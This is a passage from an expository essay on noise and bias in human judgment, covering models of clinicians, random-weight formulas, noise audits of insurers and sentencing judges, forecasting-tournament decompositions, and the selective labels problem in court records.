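
The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the formula. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains when those departures reflect real knowledge. If the departures are pure noise, *C* is zero, and the model is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge's weights have any predictive value.

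### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Meehl had collected the questionnaire profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Of these patients, 47 percent had a diagnosis of psychosis. He had also recruited 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate them. The psychologists had to place a fixed share of the patients on each step of an 11-step scale, so none could be more severe overall than another. This excluded both level noise and any general tendency to diagnose psychosis too often. The experiment therefore measured only how well the psychologists ranked the patients.

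The table gives the correlations Goldberg reported between each method's predictions and the real diagnoses. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in diagnoses that the predictions explain. The last column shows how much of the gap between the typical clinician and the actuarial formula each method closes, calculated from the squared correlations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Variation explained | Gap closed |
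|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 | 7.8% | 0% |
| Model of the typical clinician | .31 | 9.6% | 15% |
| Model of the 29 clinicians' average | .33 | 10.9% | 26% |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 | 12.3% | 38% |
| Actuarial formula | .44 | 19.4% | 100% |

Replacing the clinicians with their models improved accuracy reliably but only slightly. On the full set of patients, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Goldberg also built models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, and they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72 percent of the comparisons.

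Averaging closed more of the gap because it also removes most of the pattern noise, such as one clinician's unusual emphasis on the paranoia score. A model of that clinician would keep that emphasis. So 38 percent is a better estimate of noise's share of the gap than 15 percent.

The other 62 percent must come mostly from a shared error in how the clinicians as a group used the scores. The actuarial formula added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others, all with equal weight. Dawes reports that an equally weighted sum of all 11 scores had a correlation of .34 with the diagnosis. Neither sum has any noise, so the formula's advantage over that sum came from using outcome data to select the scores that mattered. Even the best of the 29 clinicians, with a correlation of .39, did worse than the formula. But among the 92 patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics, the typical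 clinician did better than the formula, with a correlation of .43 compared with .39.

Kahneman's explanation of why the models won holds up better than his claim about the size of the problem. A model of the group's average did slightly worse than the average itself, with a correlation of .33 against .35. If the models had won only because a weighted sum is a better way to combine scores, this model should have won too. Once averaging had removed most of the noise, modelling brought no further gain.

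The lens model equation shows why. For the typical clinician, matching was .68, predictability .46, consistency .77 and the correlation between leftovers .08. Perfect consistency would have added about .07 to the clinician's accuracy, but switching to the model also lost the roughly .05 that came from the leftovers, for a net gain of about .03. Averaging raised consistency to .89 and the correlation between leftovers to .13, so switching to a model gained less from consistency and lost more from the leftovers.

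### Weights chosen at random

In 1971 Dawes explained the success of such models much as Kahneman later did. He argued that people follow valid principles but apply them badly because of fatigue, headaches, boredom or the strength of the last few applications they read, and that the formula recovers the principles. Dawes (1972) wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

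A research assistant built 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks, choosing the weights at random but fixing their direction, so a better test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. On average these formulas predicted about as well as the models of the judges, and sometimes better. The table gives the correlations from Dawes's 1979 article. "Regression" means a formula with weights fitted to one set of outcomes and tested on others.

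| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
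| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights work because the exact weights matter little once each has the right direction. Suppose two unrelated cues are equally variable, and the correct formula weights the first cue twice as heavily as the second. A formula that instead weights the second twice as heavily as the first still has a correlation of .80 with the correct one. If the cues tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do, the correlation is even higher. Dawes called this a flat maximum, because accuracy at first falls only slightly as the weights move away from the best ones.

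These results count against the idea that a model of the judge distils the judge's expertise, because the judges' own weights didn't clearly improve on random ones in any of the four real-world tasks. The experts contributed their knowledge of which cues to look at and whether each one pointed to a higher or lower outcome. The results don't show that noise is harmless. A formula with random weights is as free of noise as a model of the judge, so consistency could explain the success of both.

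An experiment Dawes describes suggests that experts can also be good at measuring the cues. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression formula based on the recorded features did.

The grade predictions are the table's best evidence for Kahneman's argument. Replacing the Illinois students with models of themselves closed about 65 percent of the gap in explained variation between their predictions and the regression's. It closed about 26 percent of the gap for the Oregon students, 24 percent for the faculty ratings and 13 percent for the psychiatric patients. Noise can therefore be most of the problem in one task and a small part of it in another, and its share can differ even between two groups of students predicting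 the same grades.

The figures for the faculty ratings deserve the least weight. The admissions committee's correlation of .19 came from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Leaving out the rejected applicants narrows the range of the committee's ratings, which tends to make them look less accurate than they were.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested consistency more directly by comparing experts' hiring judgments with two kinds of random weighting. Consistent random weights stayed the same for every candidate, while completely random weights changed from one candidate to the next. Neither uses expertise, so the difference between them shows the value of consistency alone. Across three datasets with 847 people in total, the consistent random weights reliably outperformed the experts. In two of the datasets, the experts were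 no more accurate than completely random weights could be. Yu and Kuncel recommend that employers either control consistency or average several experts' judgments.

### Results across many tasks

The largest review of lens model studies is Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), which covers 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. The averages here come from a 2007 working paper of the same title, which covered 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average correlation with the outcome was .55, and their models' was .64. The judges' average consistency was .80. The parts of the judgments and outcomes that the linear models didn't explain had an average correlation of only .05.

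The models outperformed the judges in every category of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. Their advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable, when the judges were less consistent or less experienced, and when the judges had no chance to learn the task. It was smaller when the judges had to work out the cues instead of receiving them as numbers.

Differences in accuracy between tasks depended more on how people weighted the cues than on noise. Across the tasks, the judges' accuracy had a correlation of .77 with matching (how suitable their weights were) but only .52 with consistency (how steadily they applied them). When people could practise, they improved most if someone told them how the cues related to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the result of each case helped.

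The average gain of .09 may be too high for professional work. About 80 percent of the tasks came from laboratory studies, many with two or three artificial cues. Some studies did not report the correlation between what linear models left unexplained in the judgments and in the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed this correlation was zero, which means the judges knew nothing useful that their models missed. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the lens model equation, and acknowledged that only predictions of new cases could really test it.

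Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn. They found a smaller average gain of .07 across 52 tasks, and the models did better than the judges in 42 of them. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. The result for experts matters because Kahneman's advice was about replacing professionals. Most of these studies used written case descriptions, but economists have since run the same test on bail judges using real court records.

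Measurement error may hide part of the models' advantage. If the outcome is a test score that varies from day to day, even a perfect prediction will not match it exactly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected for such errors and for the unreliability of the judges. The correction raised people's average accuracy from .39 to .45, matching from .63 to .77 and consistency from .77 to .85.

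Using these corrections, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the models' advantage at .23 for a slightly different set of studies, about three times the uncorrected figure. But this compares the models' corrected accuracy with people's uncorrected accuracy. The corrected averages for matching and predictability, .77 and .81, multiply to an accuracy of .62 for the models. Subtracting people's uncorrected accuracy of .39 gives .23, while subtracting their corrected accuracy of .45 gives about .17. The corrected results also reverse the pattern for experience, showing a larger gain for experts than for novices, so it is unclear which group benefits more.

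### Departures from the formula that are not noise

Researchers call *R*ₛ consistency, but it measures how closely a person's judgments follow a weighted sum of particular cues. Someone who always gives the same answer to the same case can still score low on it. For example, a doctor might worry about a high temperature only in patients who have recently had surgery, and no single weight for temperature would reproduce that doctor's judgments. A doctor can also score low by responding consistently to something the researcher did not record, such as a patient's colour.

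Goldberg wrote that a simple formula can usually predict a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own repeat answers to the same cases do. This doesn't show that the formula misses only noise. Both sets of the judge's answers contain noise and the formula adds none, so a formula that missed only noise should predict one set better than the other set does.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of .78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. This suggests that about 78 percent of the variation in a professional's answers is repeatable and the other 22 percent is occasion noise. The uncorrected average consistency in their review is .77, which means that the formula accounts for 59 percent of the variation. That leaves 19 percent that is repeatable but does not follow the formula. By this rough calculation, only a little over half of what the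 formula misses is occasion noise. The real split could be quite different, because the two averages come from different studies and people who remember their first answers will seem more repeatable than they are.

The repeatable part may be useful knowledge or a fixed quirk, and Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of knowledge. The average correlation between leftovers was .17 in tasks with expert judges and .03 in tasks with novices. It was .13 when judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves and .03 when the researchers supplied them. This second difference suggests that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' formulas.

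Camerer suggested that human judgment may resemble a machine-learning model that has fitted its training data too closely. Developers usually penalise complexity to prevent this, but people seem to have no such penalty. A manager who once hired a brilliant candidate with an odd career path may keep looking for odd career paths. The manager would make the same mistake each time, so asking twice won't reveal it. The mistake is pattern noise if each manager looks for a different sign of a good candidate, and a shared error if they all look for the same one. Kahneman agreed that overfitting could describe some human overconfidence but, according to Equitable Growth's transcript, thought the processes in human judgment were quite different.

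Whether judges beat models of themselves can depend on how a researcher codes the cues. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average and their models about 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own models. This was the only published exception to the success of models that Dawes knew of in 1979. But a few firms had extreme values on many of the ratios, which distorted the formulas. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72 percent of the models beat the officers. The officers' judgments had not changed, so the first models had treated sensible responses to extreme values as inconsistency.

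None of this rescued the loan officers. Dawes pointed out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

### From predictions to choices

Kahneman expected that a program could choose better for a person than the person does by picking whatever they typically pick in similar circumstances. Such a program would be a model of the judge in a new setting. But Goldberg could check his models against diagnoses, and there is no equivalent for checking a choice of pension plan or flat.

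"Better" therefore needs a definition. If it means closer to what the person usually chooses, the claim is almost true by construction. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose a more demanding standard. They compare the choice a person actually makes, *D*(*X*), with the choice the person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time, *D*\*(*X*). Here *X* stands for the person's preferences and circumstances. The error is the difference:

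ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

"Reflective equilibrium", the term for the considered choice, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgments. The standard does not require hindsight, so a sensible investment that later loses money was still the right choice if the person could not have foreseen the loss.

Ordinary recommender systems, which suggest what similar people have chosen, assume that errors average zero once the system accounts for the person and the situation. Kahneman's program depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a person's typical choice is the considered choice, and removing the random variation brings every choice closer to it. But if the errors tend in one direction, the program learns that bias too. Ludwig and colleagues warn that an algorithm that predicts people's mistakes more accurately may amplify them.

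One of their examples shows how this could happen. In an experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just brought out a better and cheaper one. 85 percent of the students said they would spend the last million dollars to finish the project. When other students faced the same decision without hearing about the money already spent, most said no. A program trained on the first group's choices would recommend finishing the plane every time. It would have no noise, but it would be wrong more often than the students, because 15 percent of them refused to go on.

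Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing a choice's stability to find out whether it is close to the considered one. An organisation could show a small random sample of users extra information or a different description of the same options. Users who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change their minds. The test, which Ludwig and colleagues call imperfect, would expose choices that depend on wording or mood but could miss a settled mistake. A person who has saved too little for 20 years may keep doing so under any new description of a pension plan.

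They also suggest inferring what people really want from their choices, using what psychologists know about common mistakes. For example, after a long run of patients who all have a disease, a doctor may expect the next one to be healthy, although the cases are unrelated. To correct for this, an algorithm would need an estimate of how much each additional case in the run shifts the diagnosis. Psychological theories usually predict the direction of such an effect but not its size.

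Because of these difficulties, Ludwig and colleagues would prefer algorithms that help people think through a choice to algorithms that copy what they usually do. Their example is a retirement savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which a human adviser discussed each employee's finances before suggesting a savings rate. The programme offered advice to 315 employees, and 286 accepted. Among those who met the adviser, 28 percent raised their savings at once, 56 percent agreed to raise them with their next pay rise and 16 percent declined any increase. An algorithm that had learned only from their past choices would have advised all of them to keep saving at the same rate.

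## Measurements of noise in professionals and forecasters

Researchers can detect noise indirectly in experiments with models of judges, from the accuracy gained when a formula replaces a person. They can also measure noise directly by giving the same case to several professionals, or to one professional twice. Forecasting tournaments are a better test of whether noise outweighs bias, because forecasts can be compared with correct answers, which most of these direct studies lack.

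### Audits of financial firms

In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kahneman and colleagues described noise audits at two financial services firms. Managers at each firm wrote several realistic case files. On a single day, about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other each spent roughly half the day putting a dollar value on two to four cases. The researchers did not tell the employees the study was about reliability, so the employees had no reason to coordinate their answers.

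For each pair of employees who valued a case at *x* and *y*, the researchers calculated a noise index, which is the difference as a share of the average:

noise index = |*x* − *y*| / [(*x* + *y*)/2]

If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the index for that pair is the $400 difference divided by the $800 average, or 50 percent. The index for a case is the average over all pairs of employees.

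Executives at the two firms expected employees' judgments to differ by 5 to 10 percent. The average difference was 48 percent at the first firm, where the six cases ranged from 34 to 62 percent, and 60 percent at the second, where the four cases ranged from 46 to 70 percent. Employees with at least five years in the job disagreed with each other about as much as everyone else did. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that experience makes people more confident but not more consistent unless they get quick and clear feedback, as chess players and drivers do.

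The 2021 book *Noise* reports similar results for an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 executives from various industries guessed how much experts would differ, and their median guess was 10 percent. Underwriters, who set premiums, differed from each other by a median of 55 percent, and claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, by 43 percent.

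In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said that underwriters assessing the same case differed by 50 percent, and concluded that they were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. That conclusion doesn't follow. If one client's risk justifies a premium ten times as high as another's, underwriters who differ by 50 percent will still almost always charge the riskier client more. Their premiums would then contain information as well as noise, and the differences within each case don't show how much information.

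### Judges sentencing the same offenders

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) compared how much federal judges' sentences varied on the same case with how much sentences varied between cases. They gave the judges 16 short descriptions of bank robbers and fraudsters, each listing seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman and colleagues report in *Noise* that two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of three and a half years on the same case.

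The table divides up the variation in prison terms among the 208 judges in the main analysis.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Judges' average severity (level noise) | 21% |
| Judges' different responses to particular facts (pattern noise) | 23% |
| Everything else | 11% |

Disagreement over how much more harshly to punish robbery than fraud accounted for about half of the pattern noise. The last row includes occasion noise and the effects of combinations of facts. Clancy and colleagues warn that the descriptions were artificial and that the figures indicate only roughly how much judges disagree over real sentences.

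*Noise* argues that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, according to a review by Econlib, but the two were nearly equal in this study. An earlier experiment supports the book's claim better. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the reports that probation officers write before sentencing. Twenty of the reports were real ones, lightly edited and chosen to represent the judges' normal work. In one case the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, and in 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender.

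Partridge and Eldridge then ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases. Only three of the 50 were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was close to the middle, 26 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. One judge gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. But each judge sentenced each offender only once, so this variation could come from either stable differences of approach or occasion noise.

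### The same person, asked twice

Researchers can measure occasion noise only by asking the same person to judge the same case again. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was .61, according to Kahneman and colleagues' 2016 article. Jason Collins checked the original study for a blog post and reads the figure as .63. By either figure, more than a third of the variation in a pathologist's ratings was occasion noise.

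The article also mentions that when software developers estimated the same task twice, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. The figure comes from Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Seven experienced developers estimated how many hours they would need for each of 60 programming tasks, in three sessions about a month apart. They did not know that six of the tasks appeared twice. The correlation between the first and second estimates was .7.

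The 71 percent can't be compared with the insurance figures, because Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the higher estimate by the lower one and subtracted 1. By that measure, estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50 percent, but their noise index is 40 percent. The median difference was 50 percent, lower than the mean.

Applying the noise index to the published estimates gives an average difference of 44 percent between one developer's two answers, and about 66 percent between two developers' answers in the same round. Because the components of noise add as squares, occasion noise made up a little under half of the total squared noise. This figure is rough, since it comes from only seven people and six small tasks, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between colleagues is inconsistency within each of them, which a model of one developer could remove.

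The more consistent of the seven developers were not clearly more accurate, although this result depended heavily on one person. That developer, whose two estimates typically differed by 11 percent, was the most consistent but had missed the actual time by a median of 81 percent in an earlier experiment.

High noise also did not guarantee that formulas would be more accurate than experts. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared experts with formal models, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. Although a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, Grimstad and Jørgensen suggest that the models may be little more consistent than the experts, because people have to judge many of the inputs and may judge them differently for the same case. They cite a study in which 14 project leaders estimated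 the same project. Their own estimates averaged 28 months of work, with a standard deviation of 18 months. When they used a model, the standard deviation was still 14 months.

### What an audit cannot show

An audit measures how much judgments differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose a group of underwriters set premiums for one case that average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000. That produces a noise index of about 48 percent, as at the first firm in the 2016 article. If the right premium is $95,000, noise makes up more than 98 percent of the mean squared error, but if it is $50,000, noise makes up 39 percent. The audit's result is the same in both cases, so it can't support the claim that most error is noise.

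Kahneman and colleagues' estimate of what noise costs also relies on a known best assessment, which a noise audit cannot supply. They asked executives at one organisation to suppose that the best assessment of a case was $100,000, and to say how much the firm would lose if an employee assessed it at $115,000 or $85,000. The estimated cost over a year's cases came to billions of dollars.

Some scatter may also be legitimate disagreement about values. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. A majority named the same goal in no more than four of the 16 cases. For an older first-time fraudster convicted at trial, 38 percent of judges wanted to rehabilitate the offender, 30 percent to deter other people and 26 percent to deter the offender from doing it again. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer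 terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate the offender. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached in another way.

Partridge and Eldridge wrote that each judge in their experiment might have a rational and consistent explanation for every sentence, but that the explanations would have to differ from judge to judge. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group that collects court data, similarly argues in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted, because a just sentence requires discretion to consider everything about a case.

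Kahneman replies in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that diversity of opinion is often desirable, and that noise is only "the variability where you don't want it". Courts and insurers are supposed to be consistent, so a sentence should depend on the crime and not on which judge hears the case. This is a good argument about fairness, because offenders don't choose their judges, and even a principled disagreement between judges makes an offender's sentence depend partly on chance.

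However, the reply does not show that the disagreement is a prediction error. A formula could end the sentencing lottery only by adopting one view of what punishment is for, and outcome records cannot determine which view is right. Audits of insurance claims and programming estimates are better evidence for Kahneman's argument about prediction than audits of sentences, because those estimates can be checked against the actual cost of a claim or the actual hours a task takes.

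### A model of forecasters' errors

From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Because the outcomes became known, Satopää and colleagues could use the forecasts to estimate bias, information and noise together. Researchers have since applied their method to language models.

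The model imagines that many signals push an event towards happening or not happening. Call their sum *S*. The event happens if *S* is greater than zero. A forecaster picks up some of these signals, along with irrelevant ones, and arrives at a reading *R*. Both *S* and *R* follow bell curves, and the scale is set so that *S* has a standard deviation of 1. Three numbers describe a group of forecasters:

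- Bias is the average of *R* minus the average of *S*.
- Information is the covariance of *R* and *S*. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the rest of the variance of *R*, after subtracting the information.

If a reading had no bias and no noise, the true sum would lie around *R* with a variance of 1 minus the information. The probability that it is above zero would then be

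*p* = Φ(*R* / √(1 − information))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes 84 percent. The model assumes that forecasters report this *p* because they are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about them, they would correct for them.

As the game with two coin tosses showed, information and noise can both make forecasts vary, whereas bias shifts their average. Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. After seeing the first toss, the forecaster gives two heads a probability of 60 percent if it was heads and 0 if it was tails. These forecasts average 30 percent, but two heads come up 25 percent of the time.

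Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, and worded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They focused on forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The table compares untrained individuals with "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of each year's participants, who worked in teams the following year. The three forecasts show what the estimated values imply for a typical question.

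| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Forecast with no random error | 28% | 7% |
| Forecast with random error one standard deviation up | 74% | 26% |
| Forecast with random error one standard deviation down | 4% | 1% |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

About 20 percent of the questions ended in change. A rule that gave every question a 20 percent chance of change would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' scores (lower is better). This is close to what Kahneman claimed in 2017, since the rule is consistent but otherwise nearly useless. However, the rule requires knowing the 20 percent figure in advance, and superforecasters' scores were half as high as the rule's.

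### How training, teams and selection helped

The tournament's organisers tried three ways to improve forecasts. They randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial on probability, which advised them to look at how often similar events had happened, average predictions from different sources and avoid biases such as overconfidence. They also randomly assigned some to teams that debated each other's forecasts online. Finally, they selected the superforecasters by their past scores.

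To explain why one group forecast better than another, Satopää and colleagues changed the worse group's bias, information and noise to the better group's values, one at a time, and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell at each step. The order of the steps affects the result, so they averaged over all six orders. Suppose half of all events happen, and one group, with no information and unlimited noise, says 0 or 100 percent at random. Its Brier score is 0.5. A second group predicts perfectly and scores zero. If the first group gains full information but keeps its noise, its score stays at 0.5, and removing the noise then accounts for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, the group says 50 percent every time and scores 0.25, so noise and information each account for half the improvement. Averaging the two orders attributes three-quarters of the improvement to noise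 and one-quarter to information.

The next table gives the results as percentages of the expected Brier score of the first group in each comparison.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Untrained, individuals and teams | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
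| Trained, individuals and teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

All three methods reduced noise, and noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. Most surprisingly, more than 80 percent of the benefit of training came from less noise, although its designers meant it to remove biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that trained forecasters learned to turn vague hunches into numbers more precisely, for example by recognising that 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1 and 90 percent only 9 to 1. Working in teams also reduced bias, perhaps because the organisers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to question each other.

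Satopää and colleagues also estimated how much the Brier score would fall if noise, bias or missing information disappeared completely. They summarised the results as roughly 50 percent for noise and 25 percent each for bias and missing information. Depending on the group, the figures were 49 to 56 percent for noise, 17 to 35 percent for bias and 15 to 27 percent for missing information. For people without training who worked alone, bias mattered about twice as much as missing information in one comparison and only slightly more in another.

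### How much of this is inconsistency?

These results are the best evidence so far for Kahneman's view that noise is the larger problem. But noise in the model means any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Some of it would remain even if every forecaster were perfectly consistent.

The model can count consistent overconfidence as noise. Random error can make forecasts too extreme, but a forecaster can also exaggerate in the same way every time. Suppose that events happen half the time and that a perfectly calibrated forecaster has information of 0.4. If the forecaster then doubles every forecast's distance from 50 percent on the model's scale, 69 percent becomes 84 percent. The forecaster would give the same exaggerated answer if asked again, yet the model's equations give a noise of about 0.36, more than the superforecasters' 0.28. They also raise the forecaster's information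 from 0.4 to 0.63, although the forecaster knows nothing new. Moving every forecast back towards 50 percent would correct the exaggeration, but making the forecaster more consistent would not.

Another example is shared errors on particular questions, which the model can also count as noise. If a faulty poll misled every forecaster about an election, a consistent algorithm that relied on the same poll would make the same mistake.

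The 50 percent figure also depends on averaging over the different orders. The estimates imply that removing only the noise from the untrained individuals' forecasts, with their bias and information unchanged, would lower their expected Brier score by 40 percent, from about 0.25 to 0.15. An algorithm that was consistent but no better informed or less biased than they were could therefore be expected to achieve only this 40 percent reduction, even if all the noise were inconsistency.

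The model also overstates both groups' errors. Its estimated values imply Brier scores of 0.25 for untrained individuals and about 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model gets the gap between the groups about right, but its percentages are shares of an error that is somewhat too large.

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, but a small experiment provides evidence that it measures something real. People predicted the moves of computer programs playing a game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. Some people saw about twice as many earlier rounds, some saw records with random mistakes, and some saw records whose mistakes all made the programs look less cooperative. The model correctly identified these as changes in information, noise and bias, respectively.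 This supports its ability to separate noise from bias, but the experiment did not test whether it can separate inconsistency from stable overconfidence.

Averaging forecasts is a more direct test because it can't remove errors that forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so at least part of that noise must be errors that differ from one forecaster to the next. A consistent algorithm could also avoid those errors.

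### Reducing noise without AI

Organisations can therefore reduce noise by averaging independent judgments, but a large reduction takes many people. To cut the noise index at the first firm in the 2016 article from 48 percent to the 10 percent that executives expected, the firm would need to average the judgments of about 23 employees on every case, even if their errors were independent. Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50 percent, because when the right answer is near 0 or 100 percent, random errors can move a forecast further towards the middle of the scale than towards the end. Satopää and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to convert the probabilities to positions on the bell curve, average those and convert the result back.

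Training and teamwork take fewer resources than a panel of 23, and the tournament tested both with random assignment. But discussion does not always bring people's judgments closer together. Federal judges in the Eastern District of New York regularly met in sentencing councils to discuss offenders before sentencing. The ten judges from that district in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment all had at least two years' experience of these councils, but when they sentenced alone, they still gave prison terms ranging from 5 to 15 years in the same case. The experiment did not test whether the councils reduced disagreement over the cases they discussed.

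Guidelines address level noise and pattern noise by setting the weight everyone should give to particular facts. Clancy and colleagues also wanted sentencing guidelines to establish how to compare different punishments. When they combined prison, supervision and fines into one measure of severity, 39 percent of the variation in sentences was linked to judges' different views of how severe each punishment was. Two judges could agree about the seriousness of a crime and still give very different sentences. However, if the weights in the guidelines are wrong, everyone who follows them will make the same mistake.

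A "reasoned rule" goes further and replaces the overall judgment with a simple formula. Kahneman and colleagues recommended it in 2016 for firms with no data on outcomes. To screen loan applications, a bank would:

1. Choose six to eight facts that clearly matter, such as the applicant's assets, revenues and debts.
2. Express each fact as a distance from the average application, measured in standard deviations.
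3. Average these scores, counting debts as negative.
4. Decide what to do at each level of the total, such as rejecting the bottom 30 percent.

This is the equal-weight formula that did well in Dawes's comparisons. It removes noise from how the bank combines the facts, but if employees have to estimate some of them, those estimates will still be noisy.

Where people have to make the final decision, structure can make their judgments more consistent. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* lists the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which applies the rules of Kahneman's structured interview to other decisions but has less direct evidence than averaging. Presenting cases clearly can also help. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite forecasting research in which people were more consistent when the most relevant information stood out. The task descriptions in their own experiment were clearer than usual,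 so developers may be even less consistent in their normal work.

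## Records of real decisions in courts, hospitals and firms

A noise audit measures how much professionals disagree, but usually not how wrong they are. Courts, hospitals and employers keep records that can fill this gap, because they show what an official decided about each person and often what happened to that person later. Economists have used such records to compare officials with machine-learning models. Most of these studies follow similar steps:

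1. Train a model on several years of past cases to predict an outcome from the facts on file, such as whether a released defendant returned to court.
2. Apply the model to other cases that played no part in the training.
3. Find the cases in which the officials' decisions don't fit the predicted risk.
4. Check the outcomes of those cases to see whether the officials made a mistake or knew something that was missing from the file.

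The fourth step is difficult because the decisions determine which outcomes the records contain. The records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have skipped court if released, what a test would have found if the doctor didn't order it, or how long a rejected applicant would have stayed at the firm.

### Missing outcomes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes, so the observed cases are not a random sample (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If only the patients who worry a doctor get the definitive test, their results can misrepresent how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

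Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Sixty of them have a relative in court who promises to bring them back, and 10 percent of these would miss their court date. The other 40 have no such relative, and 40 percent of them would miss it. A judge who notices the relatives releases the 60 and jails the 40. The records then show that 10 percent of released defendants with this file missed their court date. A model trained on the records would give all 100 a risk of 10 percent and might recommend releasing everyone, but 22 percent would miss their court date. The model would look better than the judge only because the records contain no outcomes for the 40 people the judge had good reason to jail.

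Researchers can get around part of the problem when cases are randomly assigned to officials. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge jails 100 and releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge jails 200 and releases 800, of whom 108 miss court. A model then ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and 45 of the 100 it ranks as riskiest turn out to have missed court. Jailing those 100 as well would bring the total jailed to 200, the same as the strict judge, but only 90 of the 800 people released would have missed court, instead of 108. Researchers can observe every outcome in this comparison because the lenient judge released all 900.

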